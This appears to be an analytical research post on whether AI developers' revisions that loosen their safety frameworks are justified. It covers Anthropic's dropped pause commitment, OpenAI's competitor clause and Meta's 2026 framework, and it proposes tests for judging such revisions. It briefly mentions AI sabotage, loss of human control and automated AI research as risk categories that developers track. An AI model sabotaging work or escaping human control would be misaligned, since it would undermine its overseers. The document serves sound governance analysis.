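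Much of the disagreement over whether loosening needs more proof depends on that estimate. Someone who thinks a careful developer's pause would make the world more dangerous has little reason to demand extra proof before the developer drops its promise to pause. But that view also best suits a developer's business, so the developer should have to support it with evidence.

### Karnofsky's objection

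Karnofsky opposes a strong presumption against loosening. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that changing a commitment is either wrong or harmless. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that this shouldn't make every change hard.

He starts from how little anyone knows when writing these rules. A commitment based on correct predictions makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but one based on wrong predictions can force a company to spend its effort on less important protections. The less confident a developer is that it can write a good commitment, the more it risks by making a rigid one.

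Karnofsky also worries that if critics treat every loosening as dishonourable, the staff who write frameworks will become afraid to admit mistakes, reluctant to fix rules that aren't working, and likely to promise less in the first place. He has said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious framework in 2023 if he had expected people to see later revisions this way. He does want loosening to meet some friction, though less than version 3.0 did. He had been pushing for that revision for about a year when Anthropic adopted it.

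The public can be better off when a developer makes fewer promises. Suppose Alder would make 20 promises if revision were easy and keep 10 of them under pressure, but would make only 12 if revision were hard and keep 11. The public would do slightly better with the shorter list, and would know which promises to plan around. With other numbers the longer list would be better, so this reply weakens Karnofsky's point without refuting it.

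Critics also usually lack the trial results they would need to judge a change. Alder has a reason to publish those results if the old rule stands until it makes its case, but it does better by saying little if critics have to show that the new rule is worse. Karnofsky's own aim of making it hard to change good policies for bad reasons seems to require some demand for evidence, since people can't reject a bad reason unless they ask what the reason is.

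A harder objection to a high bar is that a company that can't easily change a strict rule may instead persuade itself that its models fall below the threshold. Karnofsky felt this kind of pressure under Anthropic's old framework. Making revision easy would reduce that pressure, but only because the company could change the rule instead of misjudging the model.

### Does a higher burden need a presumption?

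A presumption against a change is a belief, held before looking at the evidence, that the change is probably bad. A burden of proof is the amount of confidence needed before acting. The worked example contains no presumption against Alder. A critic could believe that Alder is honest and 80% likely to be right about its threshold, and still want to keep the old rule, because at 80% the expected loss from loosening the rule is more than twice the expected loss from keeping it.

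A presumption and a burden of proof often produce the same result in practice, because the old rule stays when the evidence is weak. But a critic with a presumption suspects Alder because it asked for a looser rule, while a critic who applies a burden of proof concludes only that Alder hasn't made its case yet, and drops the objection once it does.

Loosening a rule can therefore require more proof than tightening it without the presumption that Karnofsky objects to, and without making revision dishonourable. The higher burden still gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that expects to need 90% confidence to loosen a rule later will be careful about what it promises now. Developers can reduce that problem when they write the rule. Alder could label its threshold a first guess and say that it will change the number on ordinary evidence during the first year. Readers would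 know not to rely on the threshold too heavily, and the higher burden would apply only to rules that Alder had presented as firm.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written special conditions for loosening a rule because of a rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, its two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in the same area, subject to three conditions:

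- It must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must "publicly acknowledge" that it is making the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI sets no such conditions for strengthening its safeguards, so on paper the clause does put a higher burden on loosening. But the conditions become easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless. Suppose Alder had a similar clause and had promised filters that stop 99 of 100 harmful requests, while a rival's filters stop only 20. Alder could drop to 25 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from Alder's. The clause therefore lets every developer weaken its safeguards until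 they are only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other developers' safeguards. The group could accept weaker safeguards for that reason, and the framework does not require it to meet any of the three conditions first. This resembles Google DeepMind's provision on rivals' models. However, a rival's new release cannot make OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons harder to reach, because that threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

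Anthropic's earlier clause was looser in most respects. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. It did not promise to confirm the facts rigorously or to remain safer than the other developer.

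In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The promise to acknowledge risk required more candor than OpenAI's clause, under which OpenAI must admit that it is lowering its safeguards but not that its models remain dangerous. It was also closer to what METR had proposed in 2023.

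The footnote let Anthropic relax a strict rule if a rival behaved badly. Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Under its Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay except in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. Second, if it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay.

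The duty to delay therefore lapses in the first situation if the race is close, and in the second if even one competitor is careless. It also lapses if Anthropic can't tell whether either situation applies, and Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell. A lack of evidence about rivals left the strict rule in place under the old framework, but under Appendix A it leaves the company free to proceed. This is the opposite of requiring more proof to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

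The current framework comes closer to that burden by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies largely on the fact that rivals pose similar risks. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Who decides whether the conditions hold?

The companies decide for themselves whether to loosen a rule. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the change, but they would struggle to check whether it had "rigorously" confirmed a rival's conduct. OpenAI's framework also does not specify who would receive the information about the rival's safeguards. At Anthropic, the Responsible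 Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the company's framework.

Events in November 2026 showed how much can depend on such judgments. The duties to delay in Appendix A apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

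On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had "met this threshold". Zinner reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold can depend on a forecast of progress as well as on what one model can do. But outsiders cannot assess the forecast, since Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

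It is unclear whether this decision brought Appendix A into effect. The duty for a developer in the lead covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast might be enough to trigger it, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no rival was close behind. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Appendix A does not itself require one.

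Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its latest frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release and quotes Amodei saying he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei had described the company's new measures as steps it hoped to formalize, which suggests he did not think the framework already required them. The delay fits better with the statement in version 3.4 that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even where Appendix A does not apply.

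Anthropic's log of changes up to May 2026 records no use of the old footnote that permitted weaker safeguards. The company rewrote its framework instead. Karnofsky had expected that invoking the footnote would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

Use of OpenAI's clause is harder to trace. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using it, but the framework does not specify where or when. If OpenAI instead judged its safeguards sufficient because of the baseline risk from rivals, it would not have to acknowledge that at all. So even if OpenAI acknowledged nothing, a rival's conduct could still have led it to accept weaker safeguards.

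### Two US rules with a regulator behind them

US law already treats loosening a rule differently from tightening it in some fields. Under section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, known as the anti-backsliding provision, a regulator that renews or changes certain pollution permits generally cannot loosen their limits. The regulator can make an exception if it has information that was not available when it issued the permit and would have justified a looser limit at the time. The test for new evidence is based on this exception.

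Congress excluded some kinds of information from that exception, including revised test methods, so a factory can't get a looser limit merely because scientists now measure pollution differently. Under a similar rule, Alder might not be able to loosen its commitment if it had only found a better way to test its model, although Congress made a separate exception for technical mistakes in some permits. Another exception helps a factory that installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet its limit. Even then, the new limit must satisfy current national standards and cannot cause the river to violate its water quality standard. A developer that had built the best filters it could might reasonably ask for similar relief, but its loosened commitment would still need to meet a similar minimum standard.

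The exceptions do not cover competition, so a factory cannot ask for a looser limit on the grounds that a rival pollutes more. It also has less need to ask, because national standards apply to its rivals too. AI developers can be much less sure that their rivals face the same limits, which helps explain why they write competitor clauses.

The Food and Drug Administration's regulation on drug label changes treats strengthening and weakening a warning differently mainly in when the change can take effect. A manufacturer that learns of a new risk can generally add or strengthen a warning as soon as it has notified the agency, but it must get approval before weakening one. Strengthening a warning still requires newly acquired information and reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, and the agency can later reject the change. Unnecessary warnings can do harm too, because they may discourage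 patients from taking a useful drug.

Neither rule concerns AI, so they are only analogies, but both suggest ways to design a higher burden of proof. The water rule limits which reasons can justify a loosening. The drug rule settles which text applies while the question is open, without assuming that the manufacturer is wrong or dishonest. Alder could copy the drug rule by letting a stricter threshold take effect immediately and making a looser one wait for 30 days of outside comment. Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction. It promised in version 2.2 to publish a new text before any changes took effect, but since version 3.0 it has allowed itself to publish the text on the day the changes take effect.

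The analogy is weakest on who decides. A factory cannot rewrite its own permit and a drug company cannot approve its own weaker warning, but Alder can loosen its own commitments. If it sets a 90% bar and then judges its own evidence, it may decide every time that it has cleared the bar. A higher burden of proof therefore does little unless someone other than the people who want the change judges the evidence. Anthropic, for example, could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board now only has to consult, a veto over loosening while leaving the board free to tighten.

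### More proof, but equal readiness to act

A developer can require more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it and still pass the previous test, which is whether it tightens its rules as readily as it loosens them. It passes if it looks for evidence in both directions and acts once it has enough for the change in question.

Suppose Alder requires 90% confidence to loosen a rule and 10% to tighten one, as in the worked example. It finds a 95% chance that its hacking threshold is too strict and a 30% chance that its weapons threshold is too lax. Both findings meet the required confidence, so Alder should change both rules. If it raises the hacking threshold within a week but studies the weapons threshold for another year, it is less willing to tighten rules than to loosen them. The same is true if it never investigates the weapons threshold. A company that refused to loosen a rule at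 95% would also be ignoring its evidence, and would leave its customers worse off.

Requiring more proof for loosening also lowers the share of loosenings to expect from a developer acting in good faith. If Alder's rules were too strict as often as they were too loose, and both kinds of correction needed equal proof, about half of its corrections would loosen a rule. If loosening needed more proof, that share might fall to a quarter, and the chance of eight loosenings in a row would drop from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 65,000. A record of constant loosening therefore counts more heavily against a developer that claims to require more proof for loosening.

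## Which of these tests can an outsider check?

Most readers of a revised framework have the old text, the new text and whatever the developer chose to say about the changes. With these, they can apply the test for published reasons almost completely, but the other four only in part.

| Test | What a reader can check in public documents | What takes inside access | How cheaply a company could pass in bad faith |
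|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Whether the developer cites a finding, and whether it is newer than the old rule | Whether unpublished results are accurate, and whether they caused the decision | Cheaply, if a summary is enough; less so if it must publish the data |
| Published reasons | Whether it lists and explains every material change | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones | Very cheaply: someone has to write a few pages |
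| Independent review | Who the reviewer was, on what terms, and what they published | What the reviewer saw, and whether there were reviews nobody announced | Cheaply with a friendly consultant; at real cost with a reviewer who sees internal drafts and can publish freely |
| Equal willingness to tighten | The direction of each change over several revisions | Whether staff looked for rules that were too lax, and which fixes managers rejected | Cheaply, by adding minor rules, unless readers weight changes by importance |
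| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Whether the written procedure asks more of a loosening | Whether the people deciding applied it | Cheaply, if the company judges its own evidence; at real cost if an outside body can refuse |

An outsider usually cannot check whether evidence caused a decision. Suppose Alder announces in May that it has found a flaw in its test network and is raising its threshold from 10 to 30. An internal memo from March proposes 30 so that the new model can launch in June, and the engineers' report on the flaw is dated April. The report may be accurate, but Alder had picked the number before the engineers wrote the report. Outsiders see only the May announcement. A reviewer with both internal documents would see the order of events, but still would not know what Alder would have done if the engineers had found no flaw.

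### How much a result should change a reader's mind

Suppose that half of 200 hypothetical revisions are made in good faith and half in bad faith, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance of good faith at 50%. Suppose also that companies publish reasons for 90 of the 100 good-faith revisions and 70 of the 100 bad-faith ones. (More bad-faith companies do this than publish the full changelog discussed earlier, because giving some reason is easier.) Good-faith revisions then make up 90 of the 160 with published reasons (56%) and 10 of the 40 without them (25%).

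A demanding independent review is harder to get. If 60 of the good-faith revisions and 15 of the bad-faith ones get it, the same calculation gives very different results.

| Test | Good-faith revisions that pass | Bad-faith revisions that pass | Belief in good faith after a pass | Belief in good faith after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Demanding independent review | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

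Publishing reasons raises belief in good faith by only 6 points, while failing to publish them lowers it by 25. A test that is easy to pass is therefore useful mainly when a developer fails it. An honest company has little excuse for skipping something so easy, but many honest companies will skip an expensive review, so skipping the review is weaker evidence of bad faith.

These figures depend on the reader's initial estimate. Someone who thinks only 20% of such revisions are honest should put the chance that a particular one is honest at 50% after a demanding review, but at just 24% after reading published reasons.

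A result of "cannot be told" should count slightly against a company, because a company with a favourable review has good reason to mention it. If half of the companies that obtained a demanding review announced it, a reader who started at 50% and heard nothing should move to about 43%. Each revision marked so far therefore deserves a small deduction.

### Several failures can have one cause

Multiplying the tests' results is valid only if failing one test doesn't change the chance of failing another, both among good-faith developers and among bad-faith ones. Suppose this holds, and a developer fails three tests, each with the same pass rates as the test of published reasons. Each failure is three times as likely from a bad-faith developer, so all three together are 27 times as likely, and belief in good faith drops from 50% to about 4%.

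That is correct only if the three failures are independent, and they rarely are. xAI's revision of August 2025 got "not met" for new evidence, for published reasons and for the higher burden of proof, largely because xAI published no rationale. If one decision to say nothing produced all three failures, they should count as about one, and belief should stay near 25%. Passes may not be independent either, since one capable communications team can write a changelog, cite a finding and describe a strict-sounding procedure in the same week.

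A better method is to ask how surprising each new result is, given the results already known. If a reader already knows that Alder obtained a review from someone who demanded written reasons, learning that it also published those reasons should change the reader's judgment of its good faith very little.

### How outsiders find changes

Outside archives keep old texts that a company might take down. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds a plain-text copy of Meta's (2025) framework, which the company rewrote in April 2026. Copies in AGORA may lack footnotes and tables, according to the archive, so a critic whose argument depends on one word should still look for the original. But the copy is good enough to reveal changes that Meta left out of its own change log, described below.

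Software can compare versions of a policy. ConductAtlas (2026) stores time-stamped copies of companies' policy pages and marks each edit. In July 2026 it flagged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page, but the change was only a new link in the list of suggested articles. In August its "Meta Frontier AI Framework" entry recorded an edit to a list of recent news. The tool was also tracking Meta's announcement from February 2025, though Meta had by then published a new framework under a new name at a different address. Automated comparison takes little effort and can run continuously, but somebody has to point it at the right document and discard the false alarms. People who read closely, such as Zhu, have found far more that matters.

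Watchdog groups judge whether companies have kept their commitments. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported on sixteen companies that had promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt policies for dangerous models. It found that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. The group also runs Watchtower, a public dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of failures when a commitment conflicts with shipping a model. Outsiders can use a tracker like this to establish that a rule changed when a launch was near, but not that the launch was the reason. A group that looks for broken promises will also naturally record more broken promises than kept ones.

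Outsiders are most likely to learn about a developer's motives from its employees. The most consequential disclosure so far revealed one reason outsiders had heard so little from employees, but it did not reveal a loosened commitment. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. His public statement led to an open letter in 2024 asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks.

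Formal reporting channels may not help much with revisions, because they are mostly designed for reporting violations. Meta says it is developing a channel for reports of non-compliance with its framework and of serious dangers to the public. An employee who thinks managers rewrote a rule for convenience may have no violation to report, because the new rule has replaced the old one. Reports will also go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, the two people who confirm changes to the framework.

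Legal filings are useful evidence because companies can be punished for lying in them. Anthropic disclosed in one that it had met its AI research threshold. Lawsuits can reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over the kind of memo that would settle Alder's case. Their main drawback is that they usually begin after someone has been hurt. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a suit against OpenAI that the company removed safeguards over time, though the allegation concerns a consumer product rather than a safety framework.

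### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The broadest outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies returned. Seven researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Robert Trager of Oxford, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

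Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The report attributes each of its detailed criticisms to a single reviewer. These were that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how many of the seven reviewers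 agreed.

The grades are a poor guide to whether a company has loosened a commitment, because they cover its practices as a whole. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its pledge, because it had improved other practices. The evidence also predates Anthropic's July revision and November measures.

### What Meta changed

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, replaced its Frontier AI Framework. Both frameworks sort models into critical, high, and moderate risk levels. The table compares the new text with version 1.1 of the old one, and each difference with Meta's change log.

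| Subject | Version 1.1 | New framework | Direction | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a critical model | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser | Yes |
| Label for a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser in tone | Yes |
| Who can use a critical model | "A small number of experts" | People allowed by "heightened access controls" | Looser | Only in general terms |
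| What makes a model critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The same, or its further development could "substantially contribute" to one | Tighter | Yes |
| Main cyberattack scenario | Breaking into a network that follows best practice | Breaking into a typically protected network, with large losses | Mixed | No |
| Loss of human control over AI | Not covered | Covered | Tighter | Yes |

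The rules changed less than the apparent reversal in their labels. Under the old framework, Meta could resume work on a critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards, and it could release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate. Under the new one, it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. "Stop unless it is safe" and "continue only if it is safe" are the same requirement, but the new framework sets a higher standard by requiring Meta to validate the safeguards as well as identify them.

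Meta did weaken its commitment, though it didn't void it. It used to promise a pause as soon as a model *appeared* to enable a threat scenario, while staff investigated. The new conditions apply once Meta has assessed the model as critical, so a suspicion no longer clearly halts the work. The new framework also states its own rule more weakly in the table of thresholds, which allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. Meta once wrote in that table that it would "stop development and implement the measures", but it now promises only to implement the measures.

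Meta deserves credit for disclosing the new labels plainly, when many developers would have called them a clarification. But it doesn't explain the changes it lists, although the same document promises that updates will include a justification recorded in the log. The log also has no entry for version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2025 and AGORA to February.

Meta was less candid in its public announcement than in the log. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and did not mention the promise to stop. It came out on April 8 together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a new and more capable model. The timing is reason to ask whether the old rules would have held the model back. Meta wrote that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk, but did not say in the announcement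 which risk level it had assigned the model before adding safeguards.

| Test | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Not met: it referred to more advanced models in general, but cited no finding that the old rules were wrong |
| Published reasons | Partly met: it disclosed the main changes, but left some out and gave no reasons for dropping "stop" |
| Independent review | Cannot be told: two executives confirm updates, and no outside review of this one is on record |
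| Equal willingness to tighten | Cannot be told: the revision goes in both directions, but one rewrite cannot show a pattern |
| Higher burden of proof for loosening | Not met: every update needs the same confirmation, and it made no stronger case for the looser wording |

### Did the panel judge motive?

The panel mainly judged whether commitments had become weaker or stronger. Anyone with both versions of a commitment can check whether it was "weakened or voided". Reviewers also judged whether the changes were good, arguing that promises conditional on competitors encourage a race to the bottom and urging Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes. In comments the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Russell went further and said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

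The index provides little evidence about motive. The institute presents no internal evidence of why any company changed its pledge, although "backsliding" and "moving goalpost" sound like accusations of bad faith. It acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that had honestly concluded that its pause commitment was a mistake would have received the same criticism.

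As Axios noted, the institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panellists share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A reader who thinks unilateral pauses are useless or harmful has reason to discount the panel's view that dropping them made things worse. Accepting the finding about direction takes much less trust, since Meta's own change log confirms that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations".

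## Does Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment pass the tests?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could see that Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment, but they could not see why. Anthropic has explained the change at unusual length, and its critics and employees have argued about it in public, so outsiders can judge this revision more fully than most.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

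In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic printed in bold near the front. Williams and Freund record that the company also told the public it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

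Staff generally understood the old framework to require security that could keep out hackers working for a government if a model became able to speed up AI research dramatically. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop.

Anthropic could get out of the promise either by revising the whole policy through its usual approval process or by relaxing its safeguards because of a rival. Version 1.0 allowed the second only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 widened this into the competitor clause that Anthropic kept until version 3.0.

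### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone.

| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Report the risk and decide whether the benefits justify it; a duty to delay remains only in two situations that depend on rivals |
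| Safeguards for much stronger models | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Whatever the next safety level required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Has the model crossed a threshold, and do the safeguards meet the standard? | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk, including some models used only inside the company |
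| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |

If Alder rewrote its own commitment this way, it would no longer promise to hold back a dangerous model until its filters stopped 99 of 100 harmful requests. It would say that every company ought to have such filters. It would also publish regular reports on how well its own filters worked and set a goal of stopping 95 of 100 by next summer.

Anthropic also changed its standard for going ahead. It used to promise to keep risk at an acceptable level. It now explains in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, so it could in principle release a model it considered very dangerous.

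### Does the evidence concern risk?

Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement and used the framework itself to add an argument about rivals. Karnofsky also published a long personal account that emphasised flaws in the old design.

| Claim | What it concerns | New since 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Risk, but only how to measure it | Yes |
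| Governments have acted slowly | Competition, because no law makes rivals match Anthropic | Yes, though Karnofsky says the company did not learn it recently |
| One company cannot deliver the strongest safeguards alone | Feasibility | Mostly not |
| If Anthropic paused, less careful developers would set the pace | Competition | No: it is a forecast |
| The old rules distorted Anthropic's priorities and its view of risk | Whether the commitment worked | Yes |

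Experience supports the claim about tests. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before a trial ends.

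Ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous is a good reason to measure risk differently, but a poor reason to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic had already dealt with that ambiguity under the old rules by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution. The ambiguity matters more for Anthropic's hope of influencing governments and rivals, because the company had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade them to act. If it can't show that a model is dangerous, a pause may persuade nobody, and Karnofsky thinks pausing would make Anthropic look alarmist.

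On feasibility, Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But this doesn't show that the standard Anthropic now recommends is out of reach, because that standard is roughly SL4, the level below, even for AI that can automate research. More relevantly, Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect the models from government-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting them almost as severely.

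That may be true, but a promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters most when they can't be ready in time. Anthropic also acknowledges that it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then, and only its disappointment about that is new.

Karnofsky's account of how the old rules worked is the best evidence for the change. The filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons were a partial success. The target was hard but reachable, and because the framework made it a public goal, many teams cooperated to meet it. Security went less well. Anthropic focused much of its effort on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how quickly data can leave its network, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected many small fixes that would have made it safer overall. Preparations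 for ASL-4 lacked urgency because the goals seemed unattainable. He also felt strong pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, since crossing one could force a damaging pause.

Anthropic could not have had this experience when it wrote version 1.0, and the experience bears on whether the commitment reduced risk. But this is one employee's account, and Anthropic has not published internal documents to support it. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments under the pressure. His account is a stronger argument for setting reachable goals than for dropping the pause, since Anthropic could have published the Roadmap while keeping the old commitment. Karnofsky answers that staff would then have had two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and one based on whatever would make the risk very low.

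Anthropic learned that its rule was burdensome, hard to apply and unlikely to be copied by rivals. This meets only part of the test for new evidence, because none of the five claims is that powerful models are less dangerous than the company had thought.

### What Anthropic explained, and what it left out

Anthropic published the new text together with the first Risk Report and Roadmap and an account of what had worked and what had failed. It admitted that its hopes of building consensus about risk had mostly failed. SaferAI gave Anthropic credit for this public reasoning.

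The announcement was less direct about the main change. Anthropic wrote of "more realistic unilateral commitments" and of separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, but it did not mention pausing. Readers had to work out from the framework that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, or learn it from Karnofsky, who called this the biggest change in version 3.0. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

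The explanations also differ. Kaplan stressed that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", while Karnofsky wrote that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. People can support the same decision for different reasons, and Karnofsky acknowledges that his colleagues tell different stories about this one. But an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive. This matters because the design flaws would have been a reason to revise the policy even without competitors.

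Anthropic also described its old policy inconsistently. In version 3.0, it wrote that it had promised to keep risk acceptable "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. But version 2.2 allowed it to relax its safeguards because of a rival, and Karnofsky pointed to such exceptions when he answered the charge that Anthropic had abandoned a binding promise. If those exceptions meant that Anthropic hadn't broken its commitment, the commitment can't also have been too unconditional to keep.

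Anthropic did not explain some smaller changes. Williams and Freund found that it had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories without giving a reason, and guessed that it no longer considered these weapons likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Who saw a draft

TIME reported that Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He liked the emphasis on open risk reporting, but worried that losing clear thresholds that could halt development might let danger grow slowly, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

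Karnofsky also showed previews to people who gave him private feedback. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that many staff could see early discussion of the changes by January 2025, and that even more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

This is more outside contact than other developers have disclosed about their revisions, but Painter's comments are not a formal review. Anthropic did not say publicly what he had seen, whether that included internal evidence, or how it responded to his concern. It had also promised to publish changes in advance, but it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which gave the public no time to comment beforehand.

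Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, examined the old and new texts and the reasons for the change, as a reviewer should. Their analysis came after the decision and relied on public documents.

### What Anthropic added and what it removed

| Change | Direction | Could the rule hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment dropped, apart from the two situations that depend on rivals | Looser | Yes |
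| Security against government-backed thieves becomes a recommendation | Looser | Yes |
| Threshold for automating a junior researcher's work removed | Looser | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Looser | Yes |
| AI sabotage added as a category of risk | Tighter | No: Anthropic only promises to report on it |
| Regular Risk Reports, including on some internal models | Tighter | No |
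| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Tighter | No |
| Outside review of some Risk Reports | Tighter | No |
| Board and Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks | Tighter | Yes |
| Significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost | Tighter | No |

Anthropic loosened the pause commitment and the security standard largely through one decision, so the two changes should not count as independent signs of bias. Even so, the table shows that Anthropic traded rules that could stop it for duties to tell people what it was doing.

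Those duties are worth having. Williams and Freund note that no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it went ahead with its models, and that a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. Before the change, Anthropic had no duty to publish regular assessments of its internal models. Still, a Risk Report helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. Williams and Freund expect that reporting an unacceptable risk would provoke a much weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause.

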